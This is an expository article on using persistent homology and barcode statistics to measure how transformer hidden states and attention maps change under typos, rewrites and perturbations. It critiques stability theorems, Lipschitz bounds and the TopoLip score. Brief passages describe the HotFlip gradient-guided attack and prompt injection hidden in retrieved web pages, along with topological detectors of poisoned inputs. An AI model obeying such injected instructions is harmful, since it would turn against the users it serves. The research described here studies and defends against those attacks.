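# Topological measures of transformer stability under input perturbation

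## Perturbed inputs, hidden states and barcodes

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Topology is the branch of mathematics that studies the features of a shape that survive bending and stretching, such as the number of separate pieces and holes. Some researchers treat the numbers inside a transformer as a shape and measure how that shape changes when they change the model's input, hoping to learn when people can rely on the model's answers. Most of their experiments use models far smaller and older than those in everyday use, so the results may not carry over to current models.

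In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) gave language models dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, in this case "cygnet". They then put stray characters into the words that mattered most for the answer, which could turn the phrase into "a youneg s5wan". They tested each model only on definitions it had answered correctly without typos, so accuracy started at 100%. A single typo lowered it to 86% for the version of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), 93% for the 9-billion version and 95% for the 27-billion version. Most answers stayed correct, but accuracy doesn't show whether the inside of the model also stayed the same.

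A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Young" is one token, while "youneg" becomes two, "you" and "neg". For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that is the token's starting vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from other tokens, and the result is the token's hidden state at that layer, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. Attention heads carry this information between tokens, and the smallest GPT-2 model has 144 of them. Each head computes an attention map, a table of weights for how much each token draws on every other token. The model uses the last token's hidden state in the last layer to compute a probability for each possible next token, and it generates the answer from these probabilities one token at a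 time.

On its own, the clean phrase has three tokens, so every head has a three-by-three attention map. "A youneg swan" has four tokens and a four-by-four map, and "neg" has no partner in the clean version. Tsuji and colleagues therefore added a control in which the correct spelling is split in an unusual way ("a / y / oung / swan") to give it as many tokens as the misspelled one. Any remaining difference comes from the wrong letter rather than the splitting. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, had the same problem with centered kernel alignment, a similarity score that compares two tables of hidden states row by row. They trimmed both texts to 128 tokens, which made the tables the same size, but the rows still did not correspond.

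Measures of shape don't need such pairing because they work on an unordered set of points. A common choice is a point cloud with one point per prompt. In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) use the hidden state of each prompt's last token at a given layer, which they take to summarize the whole prompt. Attention maps contain weights instead of positions, so researchers first have to turn them into graphs.

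### Kinds of perturbation

Typos are the most familiar perturbation. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish four kinds: a replaced letter ("ideaa" for "ideas"), an inserted one ("greenm"), a dropped one ("Coorless") and a swapped pair ("furioulsy"). Their generator imitates real typing by using neighbouring keys on each language's keyboard and altering longer words more often. Typos lowered the scores of the 18 open models in the study, but the effect varied greatly across tasks. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the Qwen models' scores barely changed at a typo rate of 10%. On grade-school mathematics, their average score fell from about 40 to about 27 when the rate reached 70%.

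The effect of perturbation varies as much between models as between tasks. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared how well 41 models sorted 500 user requests by purpose. Typos cost Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1.3 percentage points of accuracy and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 25.9 points. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best accuracy on clean text and still lost 11.7 points. Each figure rests on one random set of typos, so the exact ranking is not very reliable. But the spread is wide, and a good score on clean text evidently did not guarantee a good score on messy text, which is a practical reason to want some other warning sign.

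Other perturbations change whole words or sentences, by swapping words for synonyms, shuffling a stretch of text or rewriting the sentence. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) uses a language model to produce rewrites at five levels: single-character errors, word changes, syntax changes, paraphrase and rambling. A reliable model should keep its answer when the input is paraphrased, because the meaning stays roughly the same. Replacing tokens at random destroys the meaning, so a different answer may be reasonable. Experiments with random replacement therefore measure a model's sensitivity, which is only part of its reliability.

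Chan and colleagues used a version of HotFlip, an optimised attack that searches for the most damaging edit. It picks positions in the text at random. At each position, it uses the gradient, which estimates how a small change in the embedding would affect the model's error, to shortlist 50 replacement tokens. It then tests the shortlisted tokens on the model and keeps the one that increases the error most, if any does. As a control, Chan and colleagues put random tokens at the same positions the attack had changed. In GPT-2, the attack disturbed both the output and the hidden states more than the control did, so the choice of token mattered, not just the number of edits.

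An attacker can also inject instructions by leaving the user's request unchanged and hiding a second task in material that the model retrieves, such as a web page. The model should ignore this second task. Fay and colleagues study clouds of such "poisoned" inputs in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

In distribution shift, the inputs as a whole differ from those used to build or test the model, as when a system tested on news articles starts to receive medical notes. No particular input has been edited, so the inputs have no clean counterparts, and one can only compare one collection with another.

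Many of these experiments end in a detector, which gives each input a score that should be higher for perturbed inputs. The usual measure of a detector is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random perturbed input scores above a random clean one. Suppose three misspelled prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The misspelled prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, but anyone using the detector must still choose one, and a cut-off that works well for one collection of inputs may work badly for another.

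### Three things called robustness

Fay and colleagues describe persistent homology, the method explained below, as "provably robust to noise". This means that the summary the method produces changes only a little when the points move a little, and a theorem supports this claim. "Stability of the measure" is a clearer name for this property.

The same work trains a classifier on these summaries, which separates clean from poisoned batches with an AUC of 1 on test data. Each batch holds 4,096 inputs, making it much easier to classify than a single prompt. The theorem about noise does not show that the classifier is robust enough to do as well on a new attack or a new kind of document, since an attacker can move the points by more than a small amount.

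Users care whether the language model's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly (stability of the model) and whether the answer is right under the conditions of use (reliability). A model can be stable without being reliable, for example if it wrongly answers "duck" for both spellings of the swan definition.

Having one of these properties does not guarantee the others. A summary that returns zero for every input is perfectly stable but detects nothing. A detector might flag every misspelled prompt while the model answers all of them correctly. The shape of the hidden states can also change while the model's behaviour, by a coarse measure, stays the same. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, followed clouds of hidden states while they trained four small models further on human preference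 data. In three of the models the clouds reorganised, yet the rate at which the models refused harmful requests stayed near 2 to 3%. That study changed the model rather than its input, and a finer measure of the output probabilities did show some change. Still, "robust" in this literature can refer to any of the three properties, and the difference affects what a result means.

### From points to a barcode

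Persistent homology starts with a set of points and the distances between them. For a chosen distance ε, the Vietoris-Rips complex has an edge between any two points at most ε apart, a filled triangle wherever three points all have edges to one another, a solid tetrahedron wherever four do, and so on for larger groups. *A Primer on Persistent Homology of Finite Metric Spaces* (2019) states this rule in terms of diameter, the largest distance between any two points in a group. A group belongs to the complex when its diameter is at most ε. Raising ε can only add pieces, so each complex is contained in the complex for any larger ε.

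The Betti numbers count the holes of each dimension at a given ε. β0 is the number of connected components, β1 is the number of loops that no triangles fill, and β2 is the number of enclosed cavities. Persistent homology also tracks individual features as ε grows. A feature's birth is the distance at which it appears, and its death is the distance at which it merges into an older feature or new triangles fill it. The barcode is the collection of bars drawn from each feature's birth to its death.

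The four corners of a square with side length 1 illustrate all of this. Its diagonals have length √2, about 1.414.

| Joining distance ε | What the complex contains | Components | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Four separate corners | 4 | 0 |
| From 1 to just under 1.414 | The corners and the four sides | 1 | 1 |
| 1.414 and above | Both diagonals as well, with every triangle and the solid tetrahedron | 1 | 0 |

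There are four H0 bars, one per corner, all starting at 0. At ε = 1 the sides appear and join the four components into one, so three bars end. The fourth never ends, because one component always remains. The sides also enclose a hole, so an H1 bar starts at 1. It ends at 1.414, when the diagonals appear and triangles fill the hole.

Homology gives "fills the hole" an exact meaning. Let the four corners be A, B, C and D, in order. The boundary of an edge is the sum of its two ends, and anything counted twice cancels. The boundary of AB + BC + CD + DA is therefore zero, because it contains every corner twice. A set of edges with zero boundary is called a cycle. While there are no triangles, this cycle surrounds a hole. Adding the diagonal AC also adds the triangles ABC and ACD, whose edges sum to the four sides because AC cancels. The cycle is now the boundary of the two triangles together,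 and homology counts such cycles as zero. In general, the p-th homology group is the space of p-dimensional cycles divided by the space of p-dimensional boundaries, and βp is its dimension.

*Manifold-Matching Autoencoders* (2026) works through the same example for a square with sides of 1.414 and diagonals of 2, which fits inside a circle of radius 1. The three finite H0 bars then end at 1.414, and the H1 bar runs from 1.414 to 2. The shape is the same, but every number is 1.414 times larger. Barcodes record size along with shape, so lengthening a model's hidden states would change the barcode even if nothing else changed. Fay and colleagues include ratios of births and deaths among their summaries partly because a ratio does not depend on scale.

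Papers also differ in how they measure scale, so their numbers may not be directly comparable. Some use the radius of a ball grown around each point, while all figures here use the distance between points. Two balls touch when their radius is half the distance between their centres, so under the radius convention the unit square's H0 bars would end at 0.5 and its loop would last from 0.5 to 0.707.

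One reads a barcode by drawing a vertical line at any ε and counting the bars it crosses. *A Topology Scavenger Hunt to Introduce Topological Data Analysis* (2024) does this for a cloud of 18 points. At ε = 1.5 the line crosses 18 H0 bars and no H1 bars, at 7.0 it crosses four H0 bars and one H1 bar, and at 9.5 it crosses one H0 bar and two H1 bars.

Studies of language models seldom go beyond H1, and the amount of computation is an obvious obstacle. A cloud of 4,096 points has about 8.4 million pairs. Computing H1 also involves triangles, and there can be about 11.4 billion of them. Detecting cavities would involve tetrahedra as well.

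### What H0 deaths measure

H0 bars can also be described without topology. The finite H0 deaths are exactly the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, which connects all the points without loops and with the smallest possible total edge length.

This follows from Kruskal's algorithm, the standard way to build such a tree. The algorithm goes through all pairs of points from nearest to farthest and adds an edge only if the two points lie in different components. As ε grows, it reaches the pairs in the same order. Each edge added to the tree merges two components and so ends one H0 bar, as *Graphical Model-based Inference on Persistent Homology* (2025) sets out. With n points this happens n − 1 times. In *Fibers of point cloud persistence*, Beers, Harrington and colleagues (2024) give a full proof of this fact, which they describe as widely known.

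In the unit square, three of the sides form the tree. The fourth joins two corners that are already connected, so it closes the loop without ending an H0 bar. This may help explain why statistics of H0 and H1 bars tend to change together, as Fay and colleagues observed in their data.

The mean of the finite H0 deaths is therefore the average edge length of the minimum spanning tree, which measures how far apart neighbouring points lie. In the square it is 1. Adding a fifth point on the line of one side, 5 units beyond the corner, changes the deaths to 1, 1, 1 and 5 and doubles the mean to 2, even though the original four points have not moved. A larger sample from the same region will also generally have closer neighbours, so a fair comparison needs point clouds with the same number of points.

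Fay and colleagues found that, in every layer, the mean H0 death separated clean from poisoned inputs better than any other barcode statistic they tested. This means that poisoned inputs lie farther from their neighbours, which may be very useful to know, but a minimum spanning tree would have shown it without any homology. To show that topology adds something, barcode statistics have to outperform simpler measures of spacing and spread. Malhotra and colleagues make such comparisons, using the total variance of the cloud and the mean pairwise distance.

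### Different clouds with the same barcode

Rotating, reflecting or shifting a cloud preserves every distance and therefore the barcode. Other changes can also leave the barcode unchanged. Four points in a straight row, 1 unit apart, have finite H0 deaths of 1, 1 and 1, the same as the square, but only the square has an H1 bar. Bending the row by a right angle at its third point makes an L with the same H0 bars. Neither the row nor the L has an H1 bar, because each edge longer than 1 arrives together with a triangle that fills any loop it would close. The row and the L therefore have identical barcodes despite their different shapes. Beers and colleagues found conditions under which the full barcode determines a cloud up to rotation, reflection and shifting, but these conditions do not always hold.

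A barcode also ignores which point belongs to which prompt. If a perturbation swapped the hidden states of a hundred prompts among themselves, the barcode would stay the same, even though the model might answer every prompt with another prompt's answer. Barcodes have this limitation because they can be compared without pairing up tokens or prompts. A changed barcode shows that distances within the cloud have changed, but hidden states can also change greatly without changing the barcode, so an unchanged barcode is much weaker evidence of stability.

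### Summaries of a barcode

Barcodes are awkward to feed into statistics. They vary in their number of bars, and there is no general way to average a collection of them. Researchers therefore boil each barcode down to a few numbers, usually for H0 and H1 separately. The common ones are these, with b for birth and d for death:

- The number of bars. For H0 this equals the number of points and carries no other information. For H1 it counts the loops that ever appear.
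- Total persistence, the sum of all bar lengths: L = Σ (d − b). The infinite H0 bar needs special treatment. *Topological and geometric analysis of cell states in single-cell transcriptomic data* (2023) cuts it off at a maximum distance, and others drop it.
- Persistent entropy. Divide each bar's length by L to get its share s, and compute −Σ s log s. The result is largest when all bars are equally long and falls as a few long bars come to dominate.
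- The Betti curve, which gives the number of bars alive at each joining distance.

For the unit square, the three finite H0 bars have a total persistence of 3 and an entropy of log 3, about 1.10, which is the maximum for three bars. Including the infinite bar, truncated at 2, raises the total to 5 and the entropy to 1.33, even though the points are the same. Figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same convention for the infinite bar. The H0 Betti curve is 4 until ε reaches 1, then drops to 1 and stays there. The H1 curve is 1 for ε between 1 and 1.414 and 0 elsewhere.

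Betti curves lose some of the information in a barcode. For example, one loop that lasts from 1 to 3 gives the same Betti curve as two loops that last from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3. *Topological Data Analysis and Topological Deep Learning Beyond Persistent Homology* (2025) notes this loss but still calls Betti curves robust to noise, since noise mostly creates short bars. Ali, Asaad and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Vectorization Methods in Topological Data Analysis*, warn that nearly identical barcodes can have very different Betti curves, because nothing limits the number of short bars. Whether the curve counts as stable depends on whether one compares heights or areas. A thousand bars of length 0.001 that start together raise the curve by 1,000 but add only 1 to the area under it.

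Elaborate barcode summaries have not clearly outperformed simple ones. Ali and colleagues tested 13 ways of turning barcodes into vectors on three image and shape datasets, and a plain list of means, percentiles, bar counts and entropy did best on all three. The comparison did not include language models. Fay and colleagues nonetheless use such a list, with 41 numbers per barcode, and Malhotra and colleagues adopted the same 41.

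### Topological and geometric measures

Barcodes are strictly topological because each bar represents a component, a loop or a cavity, even though the bar's length is a distance. Researchers also use two geometric measures for the same purpose. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a point cloud locally varies. Points along a curved wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, however many coordinates describe them. Distance mapping distortion is the distance between two inputs in the model's output representation divided by their distance in its input representation. If two inputs are 2 units apart in the input representation and 6 units apart in the output representation, the distortion is 3. A large value means that a small change to the input can produce a large change in the output.

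Both measures give information about what a perturbation does inside a model, including some effects that output scores miss, though neither counts holes. When Chan and colleagues randomly replaced 30% of the tokens or 30% of the words in GPT-2's input, the generated text changed by almost the same amount, 0.58 and 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Estimated intrinsic dimension did distinguish some kinds of damage. At higher rates, random characters and typos lowered it in the early layers, while random token replacement raised it most.

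## What the stability theorem guarantees

Fay and colleagues' phrase "provably robust to noise" refers to a theorem that limits how far a barcode can move when the points move. The theorem does not apply directly to a model's answers, and its limit becomes very loose when the perturbation is made to the input and a transformer computes the points from that input.

### Distances between barcodes

To compare two barcodes, we match their bars, either pairing each bar with one in the other barcode or deleting it. Pairing a bar that runs from b to d with one that runs from b′ to d′ requires a shift equal to the larger of |b − b′| and |d − d′|. Deleting a bar requires a shift of half its length, because each end must move that far to meet in the middle. The bottleneck distance is the largest shift in the matching that makes this largest shift as small as possible.

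Suppose one barcode has two bars, from 0 to 3 and from 1 to 1.2, and a second has one bar, from 0 to 2.8. The best matching pairs the two long bars, whose endpoints differ by at most 0.2, and deletes the short bar, which counts as half its length, 0.1. The bottleneck distance is the larger of these two values, 0.2.

The Wasserstein distance combines the distances between all matched points instead of keeping only the largest. It raises each one to a power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. In the example, this gives 0.3 for p = 1 and about 0.22 for p = 2. Papers differ slightly in how they measure the distance between two matched points, but this changes the result by at most a constant factor. As Skraba and Turner (2020) explain in *Wasserstein Stability for Persistence Diagrams*, the bottleneck distance is the limit as p grows, and lowering p never makes the Wasserstein distance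 smaller.

If a thousand bars each shift by 0.01, the bottleneck distance is at most 0.01, but the 1-Wasserstein distance can reach 10. Skraba and Turner point out that a bound on the bottleneck distance is therefore the weakest kind of stability result. They also report that the 2-Wasserstein distance has worked much better in applications.

### The theorem

The original theorem, which Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer proved in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams* (2005) and published in a journal in 2007, concerns functions rather than points. Picture the height of the ground across a landscape as water rises. Pools appear at the low points and later merge, and a barcode can record when each of these events happens. If someone raises or lowers the ground by at most one metre everywhere, no bar has to move by more than one metre, although some shallow pools may appear or vanish. In symbols,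 for two functions f and g with barcodes D(f) and D(g):

bottleneck distance between D(f) and D(g) ≤ largest value of |f − g|

The functions must be continuous and their barcodes must change at only finitely many levels, which is a mild requirement.

For point clouds, the Hausdorff distance replaces the largest difference between functions. It is the largest distance from any point in either cloud to the nearest point of the other. *Persistence stability for geometric complexes* (Chazal, de Silva and Oudot, 2012) extends an earlier result for finite clouds and gives a short proof. The result implies that the bottleneck distance between the Vietoris-Rips barcodes of two clouds is at most twice the Hausdorff distance between the clouds.

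The factor of two arises because both points in a pair can move. If each moves by at most δ, the distance between them changes by at most 2δ. A group of points that belongs to the first complex at joining distance ε must therefore belong to the second by ε + 2δ, and the same holds in the other direction. A general result in algebra then implies that the bars of the two complexes can be matched with a bottleneck distance of at most 2δ.

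Moving the unit square's corner at (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) lengthens two sides from 1 to 1.105 and leaves the shorter diagonal at 1.414. The loop now appears at 1.105 instead of 1, when the longer sides are added, and still disappears at 1.414, when the shorter diagonal is added. One of the three finite H0 bars also lengthens from 1 to 1.105. The bottleneck distance is 0.105, which is within the theorem's bound of 0.283, twice the 0.141 that the corner moved.

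The bound can't be improved in general. If two points lie 1 unit apart and each moves 0.1 outwards, the H0 death changes from 1 to 1.2, which is exactly twice the movement. For the square, a theorem by Chazal and colleagues gives a tighter bound. It uses the Gromov-Hausdorff distance, which compares the distances within one cloud with the distances within the other. This is half the largest change in any distance, under the pairing of points that makes that change smallest. *Sliding Window Persistence of Quasiperiodic Functions* (2021) notes that, for two clouds in the same space, it is never larger than the Hausdorff distance. In the square, the largest change is the 0.141 growth of one diagonal, so the bound falls from 0.283 to 0.141.

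The theorem's guarantee is strongest for long bars. If a bar longer than 4δ had no partner in the new barcode, the distance between the two barcodes would exceed 2δ, which the theorem rules out. The square's loop, with length 0.414, will therefore survive if no corner moves by more than about 0.10. Shorter bars can appear or vanish. The mean H0 death is also stable, changing by at most 2δ when every point moves by at most δ. The number of H1 bars is not, since a tiny movement can create many tiny loops. A list of barcode statistics, such as the 41 that Fay and colleagues use, therefore includes both stable and unstable ones.

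Wasserstein distances require separate stability results. Skraba and Turner proved one for Vietoris-Rips barcodes of points in Euclidean space. According to the summary in *Approximating Persistent Homology for Large Datasets* (2022), it uses a "p-Hausdorff" distance between the point clouds, which combines the points' movements instead of taking only the largest. Skraba and Turner's paper also has a section on researchers who mistakenly relied on earlier Wasserstein results.

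### From the input to a hidden layer

For a language model, the points in the cloud are hidden states, but the perturbation is applied to the input. The Lipschitz constant links the two. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) defines it as the smallest number L such that changing a function's input by some amount never changes its output by more than L times that amount.

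If the layers up to a certain point have the constant L, and each prompt's input vectors move by at most d, then each hidden state moves by at most Ld and the barcode moves by at most 2Ld. The argument is sound, but the bound is useful only if L is reasonably small.

Chaining layers already makes this difficult, because the usual bound for several layers is the product of their constants. Ten layers that can each double a distance have a combined bound of 1,024. The theorem then guarantees only that an input change of 0.01 moves the barcode by at most 20.5, even if the true change is tiny.

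Attention makes the problem worse. An attention head scores every pair of tokens by multiplying their vectors, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and gives each token a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. Kim and colleagues proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

A toy head with three tokens shows why. Let the tokens be the numbers 0, s and −s, and set all the head's parameters to 1. The first token scores 0 with every token, so it weights all three equally and its output is 0. A small change in the first token shifts weight towards one of the other two, which affects the output more when those two are farther apart. The output changes by (1 + 2s²)/3 times the change in the input. This factor is 1 when s is 1, 67 when s is 10 and 6,667 when s is 100, so no single L works for every s.

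Real transformers normalise token vectors before attention, which limits their length and makes the constant finite. Kim and colleagues warn that a finite constant can still be too large to be useful. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how large it might be. For n tokens with vectors no longer than R, the constant of one head is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)

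where ‖A‖ and ‖V‖ measure how strongly the head's matrices can stretch a vector when it computes scores and outputs respectively.

Suppose both norms are 1, the text has 100 tokens and R is 15.5, roughly the average vector length Castin and colleagues found in one version of BERT. The formula gives a constant of about 8,300. An input change of 0.01 could then move the barcode by up to 167. But the head's output for any token is an average of vectors no longer than 15.5, so two outputs can't be more than 31 apart. A cloud of last-token outputs therefore can't have a finite bar longer than 31, so the bound of 167 rules out nothing.

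The worst case is not typical. Castin and colleagues also measured the local Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate of change at one input, in BERT and GPT-2. They used passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. In BERT, and in a GPT-2 with random parameters, the constant grew roughly with the fourth root of the text's length, so a text 16 times as long had a constant about twice as large. Inputs designed to be difficult made it grow with the square root, as in the worst case, so the same increase in length would make it four times as large. In the trained GPT-2, however, the constant could grow even faster than the square root, apparently because the length of the model's token vectors varied with the length of the text.

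Local constants are more realistic, but each covers only very small changes around the input where it was measured. A 2026 review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still describes standard attention as having only local bounds, which grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs.

One can also change the attention mechanism. Kim and colleagues replaced the product of two token vectors with the distance between them. This and some smaller changes give a finite constant for any inputs. They tested small models on predicting text one character at a time, with a fixed learning rate. The best standard model had a test loss of 1.017 and the best modified one 1.008, where lower is better. Forcing the constant of each attention layer below 1 raised the best loss to 1.029 and took 16 layers instead of 8. This kind of guarantee therefore seems possible in small models with at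 most a small increase in test loss, but BERT and GPT-2 use standard attention and do not have it.

### Replaced tokens and outliers

Even a good local constant would not cover a typo, because replacing one token with another swaps its embedding for a different one, which is not a small change. If two normalised vectors have length 15.5 and point in unrelated directions, at right angles, they are about 22 units apart. A constant measured at the first vector is of little use for bounding changes over that distance. A bound would need the largest constant over the whole region between them, which brings back the worst-case formula.

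If the typo also changes the number of tokens, as "youneg" does, there is no obvious d to put into the bound.

Running the model on both the clean and the perturbed prompts and measuring how far the hidden states moved avoids both problems. The stability theorem then applies directly, without L. But once the model has processed the perturbed prompts, one can just compute the second barcode. The theorem explains why a small movement barely changed the barcode, but it can't predict the effect of untested perturbations.

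Outliers also cause a problem because the Hausdorff distance depends on the single point farthest from the other point cloud. If 4,095 hidden states move by 0.01 and one lands 10 units from the nearest original position, the theorem guarantees only that the barcode moves by at most 20. Skraba and Turner call such bounds very pessimistic for data with outliers.

Sometimes the barcode does change that easily. Thousands of points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 form a loop that appears almost at once and lasts until the joining distance reaches about 1.73, when triangles can span the circle. Adding one point at the centre makes the loop die at a joining distance of 1, because the new point then connects to every other point and the resulting triangles fill the circle. A single unusual prompt can thus shorten the lifetime of the most prominent loop in a large cloud by almost half.

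### Stable barcodes and unstable answers

Even if every constant were small, the theorem would not settle whether a model is stable. A classifier that labels a point positive if its x-coordinate exceeds 0.5 would label the two right corners of the earlier unit square positive and the two left corners negative. Shifting the square right by 1 leaves the barcode unchanged, as any shift does, but flips the labels of the two left corners to positive.

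Even a small shift can change a label, as when a point at 0.499 moves by 0.002. The barcode does not record where the cloud lies relative to the classifier's boundary, which is what determines the labels.

A barcode can also change when the model's later computations do not. Many recent models use a normalisation step called RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its length and then multiplies it by fixed numbers. Castin and colleagues show that this amounts to projecting every vector onto a sphere, so its original length no longer matters. If the unit square is centred on the origin, doubling its size doubles every number in its barcode. After RMSNorm, however, the small and large squares have the same corners, so everything computed from them is also the same.

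In the middle of a transformer this cancellation is incomplete, because the usual design adds the attention output to the original, unnormalised vector, which keeps the effect of that vector's length. Many models also normalise the last hidden states just before computing the next-token probabilities, and nothing bypasses that step. A perturbation that only rescaled those hidden states would change the barcode without changing the model's output, so an alarm based on the barcode would be false.

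### TopoLip

Chen (2024), in *Is Smoothness the Key to Robustness?*, tried to turn barcode change into a score for comparing models. The score, TopoLip, is defined as the product of two Lipschitz constants, one for the model and one for the step from its outputs to a barcode. The second constant is supposed to be the same for every model, so a lower TopoLip should mean a smoother model and, Chen argues, a more robust one.

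This definition depends on which stability result one uses. TopoLip relies on Wasserstein distances, but Chen justifies the second constant with the theorem of Cohen-Steiner and colleagues, which bounds only the bottleneck distance. A bound on the bottleneck distance does not imply one on the Wasserstein distance, as the example of a thousand slightly shifted bars shows.

Chen first compared attention with convolution, an operation used in image models that combines each pixel with its neighbours. For typical settings with random parameters, the formulas gave about 0.74 for attention with eight heads and about 15 for convolution. These are upper bounds with constant factors left out, and comparing them shows which quantity is larger only if both bounds are tight, which Chen assumes. The attention result also requires the norm of the matrix behind the attention scores to be at least 800 at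 these settings, but random matrices of the stated size would almost certainly have a norm below 1.

The experiments used ten image classifiers and no language models. Chen trained them on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Two models had only attention layers and two had only convolutions. Three were Vision Transformers (ViTs), which treat patches of an image as tokens, and three were ResNets, a common convolutional design.

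To score a trained model, Chen passed the test images through it, computed a barcode for each layer's output, and took the Wasserstein distance between the barcodes of neighbouring layers. TopoLip is the largest relative change from one of these distances to the next. If the distances are 2, 2.4 and 6, the relative changes are 0.2 and 1.5, so the score is 1.5. If they are 100, 100 and 100, the score is 0, even though every layer greatly changes the cloud's shape. Chen did not perturb any inputs, so the measured score is not the Lipschitz constant in the definition.

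Chen introduced perturbations only afterwards, testing the models on images corrupted by Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow, impulse noise or pixelation. The table gives the 1-Wasserstein version of the score and the drop in accuracy averaged over the five corruptions.

| Model | TopoLip | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Average drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, small | 0.57 | 34.2 | 0.3 |
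| Attention only, large | 1.00 | 12.0 | −4.6 (a gain) |
| Convolution only, small | 6.83 | 57.1 | 22.9 |
| Convolution only, large | 16.20 | 85.7 | 37.3 |
| ViT, small | 0.97 | 77.8 | 24.9 |
| ViT, base | 1.15 | 85.2 | 19.8 |
| ViT, large | 0.82 | 87.0 | 47.1 |
| ResNet18 | 2.29 | 90.9 | 35.9 |
| ResNet50 | 1.45 | 91.4 | 37.0 |
| ResNet101 | 1.50 | 91.8 | 33.8 |

The attention-only models have lower scores and smaller accuracy drops than the convolution-only ones, but they had little accuracy to lose. The large attention-only model, whose training failed, reached 12% accuracy, compared with 10% for random guessing. Chen acknowledges that low baseline accuracy probably explains much of these models' apparent robustness.

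The ViTs and ResNets are a fairer test, and the score predicts their accuracy drops poorly. All three ViTs have lower scores than all three ResNets, and two of them lost less accuracy. But the large ViT has the lowest score of the six models and the largest average drop. Among the ViTs, the lower the score, the larger the drop, which is the opposite of what the score should predict. Across the six models, the rank correlation between score and average drop is −0.09, where 1 would mean that a higher score always went with a larger drop.

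Chen recommends looking at the changes across all layers instead of only the largest change, and notes that the large ViT then resembles ResNet18. But the base ViT follows nearly the same curve, even though its accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, compared with 47.1 for the large ViT.

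## Attention maps treated as graphs

Researchers turn attention maps into graphs before computing a barcode, so the stability theorem for point clouds does not directly cover them. Each token becomes a vertex, and the more strongly two tokens attend to each other, the shorter the edge between them. Attention weights can differ by direction. For example, a verb may attend strongly to its subject while the subject attends only weakly to the verb.

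### From attention weights to a barcode

Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Vulnerability*, use a typical method. They rescale the attention map so that its smallest weight becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. They then average the two weights between each pair of tokens, which removes the direction, and subtract each average from 1 to get a distance. After setting every token's distance to itself to 0, they compute the Vietoris-Rips barcode. They repeat the process for a perturbed version of the text and use the bottleneck distance to measure how much the two barcodes differ.

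Consider a head with three tokens, A, B and C, and this attention map:

| Token | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row sums to 1, as in every attention map. The smallest weight is 0 and the largest is 1, so rescaling changes nothing. The average weight between A and B is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55, between B and C it is 0.95, and between A and C it is 0. The distances are one minus these averages, or 0.45, 0.05 and 1. As the joining distance grows, B and C join at 0.05 and A joins them at 0.45, so the two finite H0 bars end at these values. The edge between A and C is added at distance 1 together with the triangle, so there is no H1 bar.

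Averaging is only one way to remove the direction. Taking the larger of the two weights gives distances of 0, 0 and 1, so both finite H0 bars have length 0. Taking the smaller one gives distances of 0.9, 0.1 and 1, so the bars end at 0.1 and 0.9. In *The Topological BERT*, Perez and Reinauer (2022) trained text classifiers on barcodes using each of these three options and also the product of the two weights. The choice usually made little difference to accuracy, but in one comparison on film reviews, multiplying gave 54% and taking the larger weight gave 89%.

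Barcodes from BERT and GPT-style models are not on the same scale. In BERT, any token can draw on any other. In GPT-style models, each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens, so one of the two weights between any pair is always 0. Averaging then halves the other weight, so the distance between two different tokens is never less than 0.5.

Attention graphs of this kind go back to *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps* (Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues, 2021), which aimed to distinguish machine-written text from human writing. A graph normally needs a minimum weight for edges, and changing this cut-off changes the number of edges, components and loops, so Kushnareva and her co-authors used many cut-offs. For example, BERT reads "I love you" as five tokens because it adds a marker at each end. In one head, a low cut-off leaves six edges and two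 loops. Raising it removes the weaker edges until five separate tokens remain. Their barcodes record this removal, so they run in the opposite direction to barcodes based on one minus the weight.

Kushnareva and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the counts of edges, components and loops at each cut-off, for every head in BERT. On three collections of human and machine text, it scored 86.9, 59.6 and 63.0 out of 100, close to the 88.7, 60.1 and 62.9 of a BERT model fully trained for the task. They also call their classifiers robust, meaning that they coped relatively well with text from generators missing from the training data. That is a distribution shift, so the finding does not show how the graphs change when someone edits a text, though it encouraged others to use attention graphs to detect unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers.

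### When the triangle inequality fails

A true distance, or metric, must satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that going from A to C through B is never shorter than going directly. The three-token example violates this, because the direct distance from A to C is 1 but the detour through B is only 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. Tsai and colleagues describe setting the diagonal of the table to 0 as enforcing "metric properties", but this step does not affect the triangle inequality.

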